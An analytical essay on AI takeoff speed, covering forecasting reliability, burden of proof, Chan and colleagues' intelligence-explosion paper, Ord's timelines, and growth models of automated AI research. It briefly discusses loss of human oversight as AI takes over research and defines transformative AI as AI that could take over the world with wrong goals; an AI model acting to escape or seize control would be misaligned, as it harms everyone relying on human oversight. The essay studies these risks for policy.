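In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a government must justify its actions to people who don't share its beliefs about AI, so it should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If it restricts the open release of AI models, for example, it must explain why to everyone who loses by the restriction, and a probability alone does not explain that.

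They looked for a way to justify such a number. Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction through AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which varies greatly. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 1%, the two would give a government opposite advice.

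Track records don't show who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. But to tell with 95% confidence which forecaster is better, it would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

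Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about extinction, and only part of their argument applies to takeoff speed. Forecasts of takeoff speed also lack past cases and tested theory, but the difficulty with tiny probabilities mostly doesn't arise, because people in this debate often give fast takeoff a substantial chance, as Christiano did with his one in three. Narayanan and Kapoor also did not object to companies and other private decision-makers using such forecasts, so a foundation could accept their whole argument and still fund work on fast takeoff.

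Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique or rare events can be useful to policymakers. Aryeh Englander, a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, asked how they could be confident that restrictive policies would be unnecessary or would probably increase the risk if nobody can estimate that risk. He readily accepted their more modest advice that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates.

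In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate, superintelligent species. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that the effects of more capable systems on society will take decades because so many things have to go right first.

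That is a forecast of slow takeoff as measured by world output. It leaves open how fast AI could improve inside a company, and Narayanan and Kapoor have become more explicit about this. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In August 2026 he and Kapoor published early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research (listed in *At a glance*). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation whose subjects include the prospects of recursive self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to determine how fast AI affects society, and they want resilience to become central to managing the risks. Their framework now explicitly assumes that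 recursive self-improvement won't break the pattern, which is one of the main points in dispute, so people can't cite it as evidence that the feedback loop will be weak.

### The standard of evidence-based policy

*Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, a January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for a stricter standard of evidence in that community. It used "evidence" as people do in evidence-based policy, to mean findings that withstand wide scrutiny and replication, as opposed to intuitions and anecdotes. By that standard, neither a vivid scenario such as *AI 2027* nor a forecasting model full of guessed numbers is evidence. The post compared such models to railway budgets in local politics, where supporters and opponents of a line each adjust the passenger numbers until the spreadsheet gives the result they want. It also objected to using evidence about one thing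 as evidence for another, such as inferring progress in all kinds of work from METR's software tasks.

That last objection is often right. The wider standard, applied strictly, would rule out any preparation for fast takeoff, since the proof would arrive only during one, as Yudkowsky argued. The post's author applied the strict standard only to drastic action and to charitable money that could go elsewhere. He accepted hypothetical AI threats as part of general emergency planning, which is cheap, and agreed in the comments that weaker evidence is enough to fund new research.

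One commenter answered that keeping the status quo is also a decision and may rest on no better evidence. The commenter compared an investment that will almost certainly return 1–2% with one that will return somewhere between 0 and 10%. Most people would expect a higher return from the uncertain one. The author replied that the real alternative to spending on AI is another cause with proven benefits, and that if weak evidence counts, creationists can claim some too. The point about alternatives is strong for a charity, which can always spend the money on something else. It is weaker for a government deciding whether to let AI development continue at full speed, since it has no well-tested alternative.

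Another commenter suggested that if one estimate is ten times less certain than another, it should be divided by a hundred, because people who pick the most promising cause tend to pick one they have overestimated. This rule of thumb is right only in some cases. Suppose the true values of different causes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate has a typical error of *s*. If the true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best guess is the estimate divided by 1 + *s*². If *s* is 10 for one cause and 100 for another, the second estimate should be divided by a number about a hundred times larger than the first. If *s* is 0.1 and 1, that number is only about twice as large. Thin evidence is therefore a reason to discount an estimate, sometimes drastically, but a large enough estimated benefit can still be large after the discount.

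### Where the burden of proof lies

The less likely a claim was to begin with, the more evidence it needs. Suppose we are twenty times more likely to see a set of arguments and measurements if a claim is true than if it is false. Someone who first gave the claim a one in a thousand chance should now give it about 2%, while someone who first gave it a one in ten chance should now give it about 69%. These two people could agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about whether it is enough.

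Holden Karnofsky argued in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that the starting probability of transformative AI is not especially low. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which produced most of the reports he relied on. He thought that people who call a claim too wild are usually looking at it in some simple way that makes it improbable. For example, most start-ups don't become Google, and most centuries can't be the most important in history. He tried to put numbers on several such reactions. If humanity has thousands of centuries behind and ahead of it, the chance that any given century is the most important might be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. After allowing for how recently civilisation began, he got about 1 in 1,000, still roughly a hundredth of his own estimate for this century. He therefore accepted that he had something to prove, and pointed to further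 signs that this century is unusual.

His other starting points were higher. One report gave an 8% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 and 20% by 2100, based only on how long people had been trying to build it, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they had not succeeded. Karnofsky also found less repeated hype in AI's history than people suppose, with the worst of it between 1956 and 1973. Scott Alexander made the related point in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) that if something will happen at an unknown time, a cautious person who keeps warning of it will be wrong every time until it happens.

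Most of this concerns timelines rather than takeoff speed. Economic history does bear on speed, but Karnofsky and Thorstad interpret similar facts in opposite ways. Growth accelerated over most of human history but has been fairly steady for the last two centuries or so. One model that extends the earlier acceleration has the economy exploding between 2043 and 2065. Thorstad thinks rapid growth normally levels off, as population growth has. Karnofsky thinks the pause in acceleration may be temporary. More people used to mean more ideas, more ideas meant more wealth, and more wealth meant more people, until richer families began to have fewer children. AI that can do research could restore the loop. This is a specific reason why the past slowdown might not be a guide to the future, but Karnofsky warns against putting too much weight on the projection, and a second report he cites found both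 explosive growth and stagnation plausible.

His more general argument is about standards of proof. Some people presumably do live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to conclude that they don't. A rule against believing anything that sounds wild would do that. So would a rule against acting before experts agree, when the question has no established field of experts. This is a good objection to blanket rules, but it does not affect Thorstad's four grounds about the world, which are specific reasons to expect AI progress to slow down.

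### Ignorance and safety

Alexander has attacked the different mistake of concluding that things will be fine because nobody has any idea how they will go. He calls this the safe uncertainty fallacy, and in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* he accused the economist Tyler Cowen of it. Cowen had written that nobody foresaw the effects of fire or the printing press, that every particular future for AI is a distant possibility, and that society should therefore go ahead with AI.

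Alexander asked readers to imagine that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but that would not reassure anyone. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance would not help, because the items need not be equally likely. Base rates don't help much either. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests that AI is safe. But by Alexander's count, about a dozen human ancestors have given rise to a more intelligent species that then wiped them out, which suggests the opposite.

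He is right that ignorance does not favour the safe outcome, but it doesn't favour the dangerous one either. His own rule of giving a statement a 50% chance under total uncertainty fails for the reason he gives against the list of aliens. Someone who knows nothing about takeoff can't give 50% each to "under a week", "between a week and a year" and "over a year", because the total would be 150%. Any usable probability has to come from at least a rough view of how AI progress works.

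The charge doesn't apply to Garfinkel, who never inferred safety from the weakness of the arguments. It would apply to Thorstad only if the paper's case rested entirely on the demand for extraordinary evidence, and the paper gives four other grounds. It does apply to anyone who treats uninterrupted AI development as the neutral choice when the evidence is thin, because continuing also relies on a guess about how takeoff will go.

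### Weak arguments, improbable conclusions and spending

Critics of fast takeoff may mean that the arguments for it are weak, that it is improbable, or that it should not guide spending. Each of these claims can be true without the others, though people often treat them as one. Refuting every argument for fast takeoff would return its probability to what it was before anyone made those arguments, which need not be close to zero. To show that fast takeoff is improbable, a critic needs reasons to expect something else, as Thorstad recognised. Garfinkel thought the arguments weak, took no firm position on the probability, and still wanted more people to work on AI safety.

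It can also be worth spending money to prepare for an improbable outcome, as with the cheap contingency plan described earlier. Conversely, someone might think fast takeoff likely and still refuse to spend anything on it, because nothing people do now would make a difference. Garfinkel's Englishman in 1780 was in that position, and better evidence about the speed of the Industrial Revolution would not have changed it.

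Thin evidence is a much stronger objection to a law or a long halt than to research that might add to the evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments restricting people on the basis of unexplained probabilities, but they have started an organisation to study the prospects of recursive self-improvement. The forum post opposes drastic action but accepts cheap preparation and more research.

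## The view that partial evidence is enough to act on

Some people agree with much of what the critics say about missing data, but still want governments and researchers to act now on the thin evidence there is about takeoff speed. They are less sure than Yudkowsky that a fast takeoff will come, and they disagree about how much effort should go to the fastest scenarios.

### The case for urgent preparation

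The most prominent statement of this view is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 authors include the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The paper defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven speed-up that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. It focuses on one driven by software alone, because developers can use better software in further research almost at once, while new chips and factories take years.

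They think diminishing returns would probably not stop the feedback loop, but they acknowledge that this view rests on limited data and simplified models. They also acknowledge that their evidence on whether a shortage of computing power would stop it is mixed, and that they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow it down. They conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an explosion that fits what people know so far. This is a modest claim, because many things that fit the available evidence never happen.

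The argument therefore depends largely on the stakes and the timing. Chan and colleagues expect an explosion to speed up some threats more than the defences against them. AI could help to design both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. As AI took over research, people could also lose the chance to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. If one state looked likely to gain a decisive military lead, its rivals might be tempted to strike first. Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the harm might be smaller. AI might far surpass people in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it does so in general, and it might speed up safety research too.

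Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion would move faster than normal policymaking, and that legal and institutional safeguards can take years to set up. They want governments to make preparations that can be "activated as evidence about benefits and risks emerges". Yudkowsky also argued that the decisive evidence would come too late, but Chan and colleagues conclude from this only that people should prepare for an explosion, whether or not one is likely.

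### Which of the proposals would produce evidence

Chan and colleagues' top priority for policymakers is to find out what is happening inside AI companies. Developers use their newest systems internally before anyone else sees them, and existing reporting rules either don't cover this use adequately or don't specify what to report. Chan and colleagues suggest standard reports to governments and auditors on how much of the research AI does and how fast it is progressing. They would also like to know how companies divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, which would help them estimate the strength of the feedback loop. Governments might go further and place inspectors inside companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

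Their second priority is to develop ways to steer and constrain an explosion. These include safety conditions for continued development, limits on how much capabilities may rise in a given period, and ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres. Their third is to help society adapt, with emergency plans, checks on how governments use AI, and better defences against engineered diseases.

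Only the reporting and inspection measures serve mainly to gather evidence, though a few of the others would provide some as a by-product. War games can show how officials might react to an intelligence explosion, and research on verification can show whether a treaty is enforceable. A cap on capabilities would restrict companies from the first day, and people would learn rather little about takeoff speed from it.

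Evidence can be worth paying for even when the action it might lead to is not yet justified. In the invented example from earlier, fast takeoff has a 15% chance, and a long halt costs 40 and prevents a loss of 100 if takeoff is fast. Halting now is not justified, because it would save only 15 on average. Suppose that company reports would raise an alarm in 80% of cases where takeoff was going to be fast, and a false alarm in 10% of the others. After an alarm, the probability of fast takeoff would be about 59%, which is enough to justify the halt. A government that halted only after an alarm would save 12 on average and spend 8.2, so the reports would be worth up to 3.8.

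That value disappears if the alarm comes too late, or if the government then needs two years to pass a law. This is the best reason to build some of the tools for constraining AI before anyone knows whether they will be necessary. The need for a timely alarm is also a weakness in the proposal, because nobody yet knows exactly what should set it off. Chan and colleagues say that an intelligence explosion is tricky to define precisely, and they leave the definition to future work.

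Reporting rules are also easier to defend against Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to restrictions based on contested probabilities. A sceptic who expects bottlenecks to slow AI research has as much to gain from the reported data as someone who expects an intelligence explosion. Tools for constraining AI are harder to defend this way. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed tools could let a government slow down every company except one it favours, and they ask policymakers to weigh both that danger and the harm from delayed progress.

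### Chappell's minimal argument

In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2026) tries to find the least that someone must accept to take AI risk seriously. He starts from the claim that superintelligent AI is only a matter of time. He argues that nobody can be confident it is more than a decade away, that a reasonable person should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years, and that nobody can be confident humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk is credible and near-term, and that it warrants urgent research and precaution.

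The 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, so someone who thinks superintelligent AI would have a one in ten chance of killing everyone would put the risk of that disaster at 0.1%. That may still be enough for Chappell's purpose, because he is addressing people who think AI safety is not worth discussing at all, and he leaves open what the precautions should be. His argument also does not depend on a fast takeoff, and he adds that AI could gradually push people out of control of their own affairs. The argument therefore supports caution about AI in general, but gives no particular reason to prefer preparations that help only if takeoff is fast.

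An AI researcher replied in a comment that AI risk is no longer neglected, since AI companies, universities and even some governments take it very seriously. The researcher also thought that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist, and put the chance of superintelligence in any one decade far below 1%. Chappell answered the point about probability but said he didn't know enough about AI safety research to judge the rest.

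The objection about neglect is a good one for a donor deciding where the next pound should go, but much weaker as advice to society as a whole. Another commenter thought society should spend something on the risk, but gave his own money to animal welfare. A crowded field can also leave particular jobs undone. If Chan and colleagues are right about the gaps in reporting rules, governments still lack an adequate view of automated research inside companies, despite all the money and attention devoted to AI safety.

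### Whether high stakes can make a weak argument binding

Another commenter put the risk of human extinction in the next ten years, from any cause, at one in ten million. With eight billion people alive, that is about 800 expected deaths, while a 1% risk would be about 80 million. People who hold these two views agree about how bad extinction would be and disagree only about its probability. High stakes can make a low probability matter, but they aren't evidence of whether that probability is 1% or one in ten million.

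Without some limit, an argument from stakes could justify almost anything. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to do enormous good with it. However little you believe him, he can always promise enough good that you should hand it over to maximize expected value. In an online discussion, Chappell leaned towards treating astronomical stakes in such cases as a sign that the probability is proportionately negligible. If a promise ten times as large is at most a tenth as likely to be true, the stranger gains nothing by raising it. Chappell finds the stakes of existential risk much more credible than the stranger's, but he had little to add for anyone who disagrees.

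That leaves the judgement itself without much support, so it helps to ask whether the reasons given for a probability would support unrelated claims equally well. One of Chappell's critics asked whether people should also give Hinduism more than a 1% chance of being true, since far more professors believe in it than expect AGI soon. The reply was that AGI breaks no known law of physics, and that some of the world's most capable companies are trying to build it. This is a good reply because its reasons are specific to AGI. Evidence that AI is doing a growing share of AI research would be relevant to takeoff speed in the same way, but "nobody can rule it out" would not, because it applies to nearly any claim.

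High stakes also count both for and against a precaution such as a halt. A halt might prevent a catastrophe by giving safety researchers more time, but it might also cause one if computing power accumulated during the halt and many developers raced ahead once it ended. If the first effect lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point and the second raises it by one point, the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect whether the halt is a good idea. An argument from high stakes therefore needs evidence about the precaution's net effect, and that evidence may well be thinner than the evidence about takeoff speed.

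People who argue from high stakes should also be able to say what would make them less worried, because a case that no finding could weaken rests on the stakes alone. Chan and colleagues partly do this. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion looks impossible if the computing power needed for useful experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Reports from companies could show that it does, which would weaken the case for preparing.

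### Ord's case for a wide range

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, starts from disagreement among experts instead of from the stakes. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026), an essay that the research organisation Forethought also published, is about when transformative AI will arrive. He defines this as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median date is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

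Informed people disagree widely about such dates. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gave a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord thinks that anyone with a narrow range has to assume, with little reason, that most of the well-informed people whose estimates fall outside it are wrong.

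Many of these people are also very unsure. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is known for expecting advanced AI soon. His most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would come by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast by US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two-thirds of the probability.

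This is a strong argument against confidence in any one date, but it doesn't show that the truth lies within the range of expert forecasts, since experts can all be wrong in the same direction. Ord cites Metaculus forecasts in which the average expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over five years. Forecasters who move together are probably relying on much the same evidence, so their disagreements at any one time may understate the uncertainty.

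Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. One is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible timeline they like best. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because it may not erupt. This resembles Astral Codex Ten's "safe uncertainty fallacy", but Ord's warning is more general because it also applies to someone who picks the most alarming timeline and ignores the rest. The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty goes away. Ord thinks it probably won't until transformative AI is nearly here, when only the crudest responses will still be possible.

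### What carries over to takeoff speed

Ord's dates provide almost no evidence about takeoff speed, which he covers in a separate paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026). There he looks at how much each generation of AI improves on the last and how long each takes to produce, neither of which depends on the year the process starts. In an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he said that he thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely but credible, and that this is reason enough to prepare now.

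His reasoning applies to takeoff speed better than his numbers do, because informed people disagree about takeoff speed too. Suppose three equally well-informed people put the chance of fast takeoff at 60%, 33% and 5%. Someone with no reason to prefer any of these estimates might take the average, about 33%. In the earlier examples, that is enough to favour work on fast takeoff but not the long halt, which needed 40%. So someone can be very uncertain about takeoff speed and still have good reason to choose some plans and reject others.

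Ord's warning against waiting applies even more strongly to speed, because the clearest evidence would arrive only during the takeoff itself.

In the interview, Ord says that if the volcano may erupt within a year, the town has no time to build earthworks and needs an evacuation plan. If the eruption may be ten years away, the town should also start building earthworks. For takeoff speed, the equivalent of the evacuation plan might be an emergency procedure that officials can use within days, and the equivalent of the earthworks might be a regulator that learns from each new generation of AI.

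The comparison is limited because a late arrival of AI gives people more time to prepare before takeoff starts, while a slow takeoff gives them more time once it has started, when AI is already changing the world and can do some of the work. An organisation that takes five years to build could be extremely useful if AI arrives in 2038, even if takeoff then lasts only a month. So Ord's argument for long projects doesn't count against preparing for fast takeoff.

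### Hedging and betting

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more effort than its probability alone would justify, because people will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society do too little of this. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from hedging to betting on early arrival, so that too few of them are doing work whose benefits come later.

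To show what such a bet can miss, he uses the example of writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real effect. He gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He used to think there was no time for another book, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A project that would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one would be worth choosing even if it lost half its value this way.

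His suspicion about the field is plausible, but he has little evidence for it beyond seeing many more appeals for work on short timelines than on long ones. He says he isn't sure, because it is hard to know everything people are working on. One commenter thought the opposite, at least about researchers outside alignment, who often assume they will have many years for their work to pay off. Another argued that work that prepares for AI arriving early usually stays useful if it arrives late, and that the reverse is less often true. That depends on the work. Rules for reporting on automated research could still be useful in 2038, but a strategy built around the current US president probably would not be.

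Ord's warning and the call for urgent preparation are partly aimed at different people. Chan and colleagues are writing for policymakers, and Ord agrees that governments are not doing enough about the possibility that AI arrives very soon, so a minister could follow both. The conflict is sharper for a foundation or a young researcher. If most of the field is already preparing for an early explosion, one more person may do more good elsewhere, even if Chan and colleagues' argument is correct. Ord co-wrote the earlier essay that recommended concentrating on fast takeoff, and its case for doing so gets weaker as more people follow the advice.

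Ord also worries that if a widely quoted year passes and nothing dramatic happens, people may stop listening to those who named that year, just when their advice might become more important. Chan and colleagues take some of this risk when they cite trends that would have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028, though they call these extrapolations tentative.

Ord, however, supports a stronger restriction than Chan and colleagues do. They ask governments to develop ways of constraining an explosion, while he supports, in the interview with Wiblin, a moratorium on superintelligence that would last until society found a compelling reason to lift it. He thinks anyone who imposes enormous risks on strangers should have to meet ordinary standards of evidence, so developers should have to justify going ahead. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on governments that want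 to restrict people. When the evidence is thin, whoever has to prove their case will usually lose, so this disagreement could easily matter more to the decision than anything people learn about takeoff speed.

### Whether hedging spreads effort too thinly

Hedging between fast and slow takeoff fails if it leaves every project too small to work. Suppose a field has 100 units of effort and two projects, one for each scenario, and each project needs 60 units before it achieves anything. An equal split would give each project 50 units and achieve nothing, so the field should choose one. But if each project gets most of its benefit from the first 20 units, splitting the effort is better than putting it all into one.

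A government could probably make several of the preparations that Chan and colleagues propose alongside other work. For example, it can write emergency plans and run war games without giving up much else. A system for verifying an international agreement is more likely to need a full commitment, since an agreement that countries can easily evade may be worth very little.

Ord recommends that individuals specialise, while the field as a whole covers every plausible period. Otherwise, a thousand researchers might each spend one day a week on fast takeoff without any of them learning enough to be useful. Specialising works only if somebody can see how the effort is divided, because people who choose independently may all choose the scenario that seems most important. A large funder could check this fairly easily by asking the people it supports which takeoff speeds their work would be useful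 under. The answers would also help show whether the field is preparing for a range of speeds or relying on one.

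## Whether automated research would outrun diminishing returns

Thorstad's figures for drugs and computer chips show that ideas get harder to find, but they don't show whether AI that does its own research would improve fast enough to make up for it. Economists use a model to weigh these two effects against each other, and most of the numerical argument about an intelligence explosion driven by software alone depends on one number in it.

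### The growth model

The number is *r*, the returns to research effort. Tom Davidson, who has built several of the main takeoff models, defined it in a passage that *The AI explosion might never happen* quotes: each time total research input doubles, output doubles *r* times. Let *A* be software efficiency, meaning how much a fixed stock of computers can do, and let *E* be all the research effort so far. If both start at 1, the definition gives

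A = E^r

so a 1% rise in *E* raises *A* by about *r*%. After full automation, software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so the effort added each month is proportional to *A*. Call it *kA*. Total effort then grows at the rate *kA*/*E*, and efficiency grows *r* times as fast as that. Since *E* equals A^(1/r),

growth rate of A = r × k × A^(1 − 1/r)

As software improves, growth speeds up if *r* is above 1, because the exponent is positive, and slows down if *r* is below 1. For example, if *r* is 2, doubling total effort gives four times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of effort takes about half as long. If *r* is 0.5, the same doubling gives only 41% more researchers, so the next one takes longer than the last.

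*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better software makes AI training about six times as efficient each year. If full automation begins at that pace and nothing else slows progress, the pace becomes ten times faster after 0.9 / ((1 − 1/r) × 1.79) years, where 1.79 is the natural logarithm of 6.

| *r* | Time until the pace is ten times faster | Rise in efficiency by then |
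|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | never (the pace halves in 2.2 years) | – |
| 1.2 | 3.0 years | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.1 years | about 130-fold |

At ten times the starting pace, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. So a fairly small change in *r* determines whether progress explodes within about a year or gradually fades.

The last column matters because software can't become more efficient forever. If the limit were a thousandfold gain, the pace at *r* = 1.2 would never get much above three times its starting level. Chan and colleagues accept that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches its limit, and that nobody knows how far away that limit is. The starting pace matters less. With starting growth of threefold a year instead of sixfold, all the times in the table would be about 60% longer.

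### Where the estimates of r come from

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth compared progress in AI software with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns.

Later that year Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort, along with existing estimates of how quickly the field's software had become more efficient. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest was for language models.

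The estimates are very uncertain. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.07 to 3.21. In the worked example, progress reaches a tenfold pace in about nine months at the top of that interval. At the bottom, it takes nearly eight years, and efficiency would first have to rise more than a quadrillionfold, which is hard to believe. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which progress fades.

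Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from others. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, uses a technique inspired by work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of progress for each field, so they had to assume that software had improved at a constant rate.

They also estimated *r* without counting papers. From late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing power at two-thirds, roughly its share of the research budget, gives growth in total research input of about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which puts *r* at about 0.95, just below the threshold.

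Chan and colleagues point out errors in both directions in estimates of *r*. Computing power grew rapidly while researchers were making these software improvements, and some of them help only very large models, so *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of computers than past progress suggests. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, which would make *r* higher.

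### A second unknown, and what the model leaves out

A fuller version of the model includes λ (lambda), which describes how much faster a larger team works at any given moment. λ is 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, and lower if they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent in the growth formula becomes λ(1 − 1/*r*), so *r* still determines whether progress accelerates, but λ affects how soon.

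Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, getting an *r* of about 1.39 and a λ of 1.40. They found that the pace would rise more than tenfold in about 17 months, though solving their equation exactly gives 15. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and hope that *r*, which is a ratio, is more reliable than its inputs. With the same *r*, reaching the tenfold pace takes 21 months if λ is 1 and 30 months if λ is 0.7.

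The model is also a poor guide to what happens on the first day of full automation. Economists designed it for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, if expert-level AI cost no more to run than today's systems, while leading companies employ only thousands. Taken literally, the simple model implies that a workforce a thousand times larger would immediately make research a thousand times faster. Ho and Whitfill reject this kind of result, because even infinitely many copies of a star researcher would have to wait for experiments to finish.

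Ord makes a different objection in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He says most of these models describe a "labour explosion", because the AI in them becomes cheaper to run rather than more intelligent. He thinks this may make them a lower limit, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent and would presumably choose the better mix of the two. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how much research a more intelligent AI could do. Ho and Whitfill note that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high, which would raise *r*, but that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower it.

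### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas, which takes computing power (compute). The simple model leaves this out by assuming that twice as many AI researchers always means twice as much research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. The usual measure is the elasticity of substitution. It is above 1 if the two inputs are substitutes, meaning that companies shift strongly toward whichever gets cheaper. It is below 1 if they are complements, meaning that companies need both in fairly fixed proportions, so a shortage of one limits what more of the other can achieve. The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

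The main version gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2.58, meaning that each time compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies used nearly 400 times as much of it per employee. Compute and labor therefore appear easy to substitute for each other, which would leave room for a software explosion.

But companies might have bought all that compute because their best models were getting much larger, and an experiment that shows what works in a large model may itself have to be large. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated the elasticity at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. Better algorithms don't solve this problem by themselves, because they make the experiments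 and the frontier models more efficient in the same proportion.

The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They also had to assume, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year. An error in this ratio would matter little if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

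Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case where compute stays fixed but never completely blocks progress. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling AI labour raises total research effort by only 26%. The effective value of *r* falls to a third of the original estimate, so their central estimates drop to between about 0.4 and 0.6. Only an original estimate above 3 would stay over the threshold.

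Even if compute does limit research, it may do so only after a large speed-up. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83, which makes compute and labour mild complements. With unlimited superintelligent labour and today's compute, software progress would reach a maximum of about 30 times its current pace, and a year's progress would take less than two weeks. This limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. If labour and compute have equal weight, lowering the elasticity from 0.83 to 0.5 reduces the limit from 32 times the current pace to twice the current pace.

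Compute can also grow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two loops, in which AI designs better chips and helps to produce more of them. Better AI also earns money, which pays for more chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that such loops add up, so two loops can together sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. An *r* below 1 is therefore good evidence against an explosion from software alone, but much weaker evidence that AI progress will never accelerate.

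### Data

Developers have trained AI largely on text from the internet, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of such text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, AI systems already produce some of their own training data, because a computer can check which of their attempts succeeded. Much of AI research can be checked in a similar way, since an AI can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result improves.

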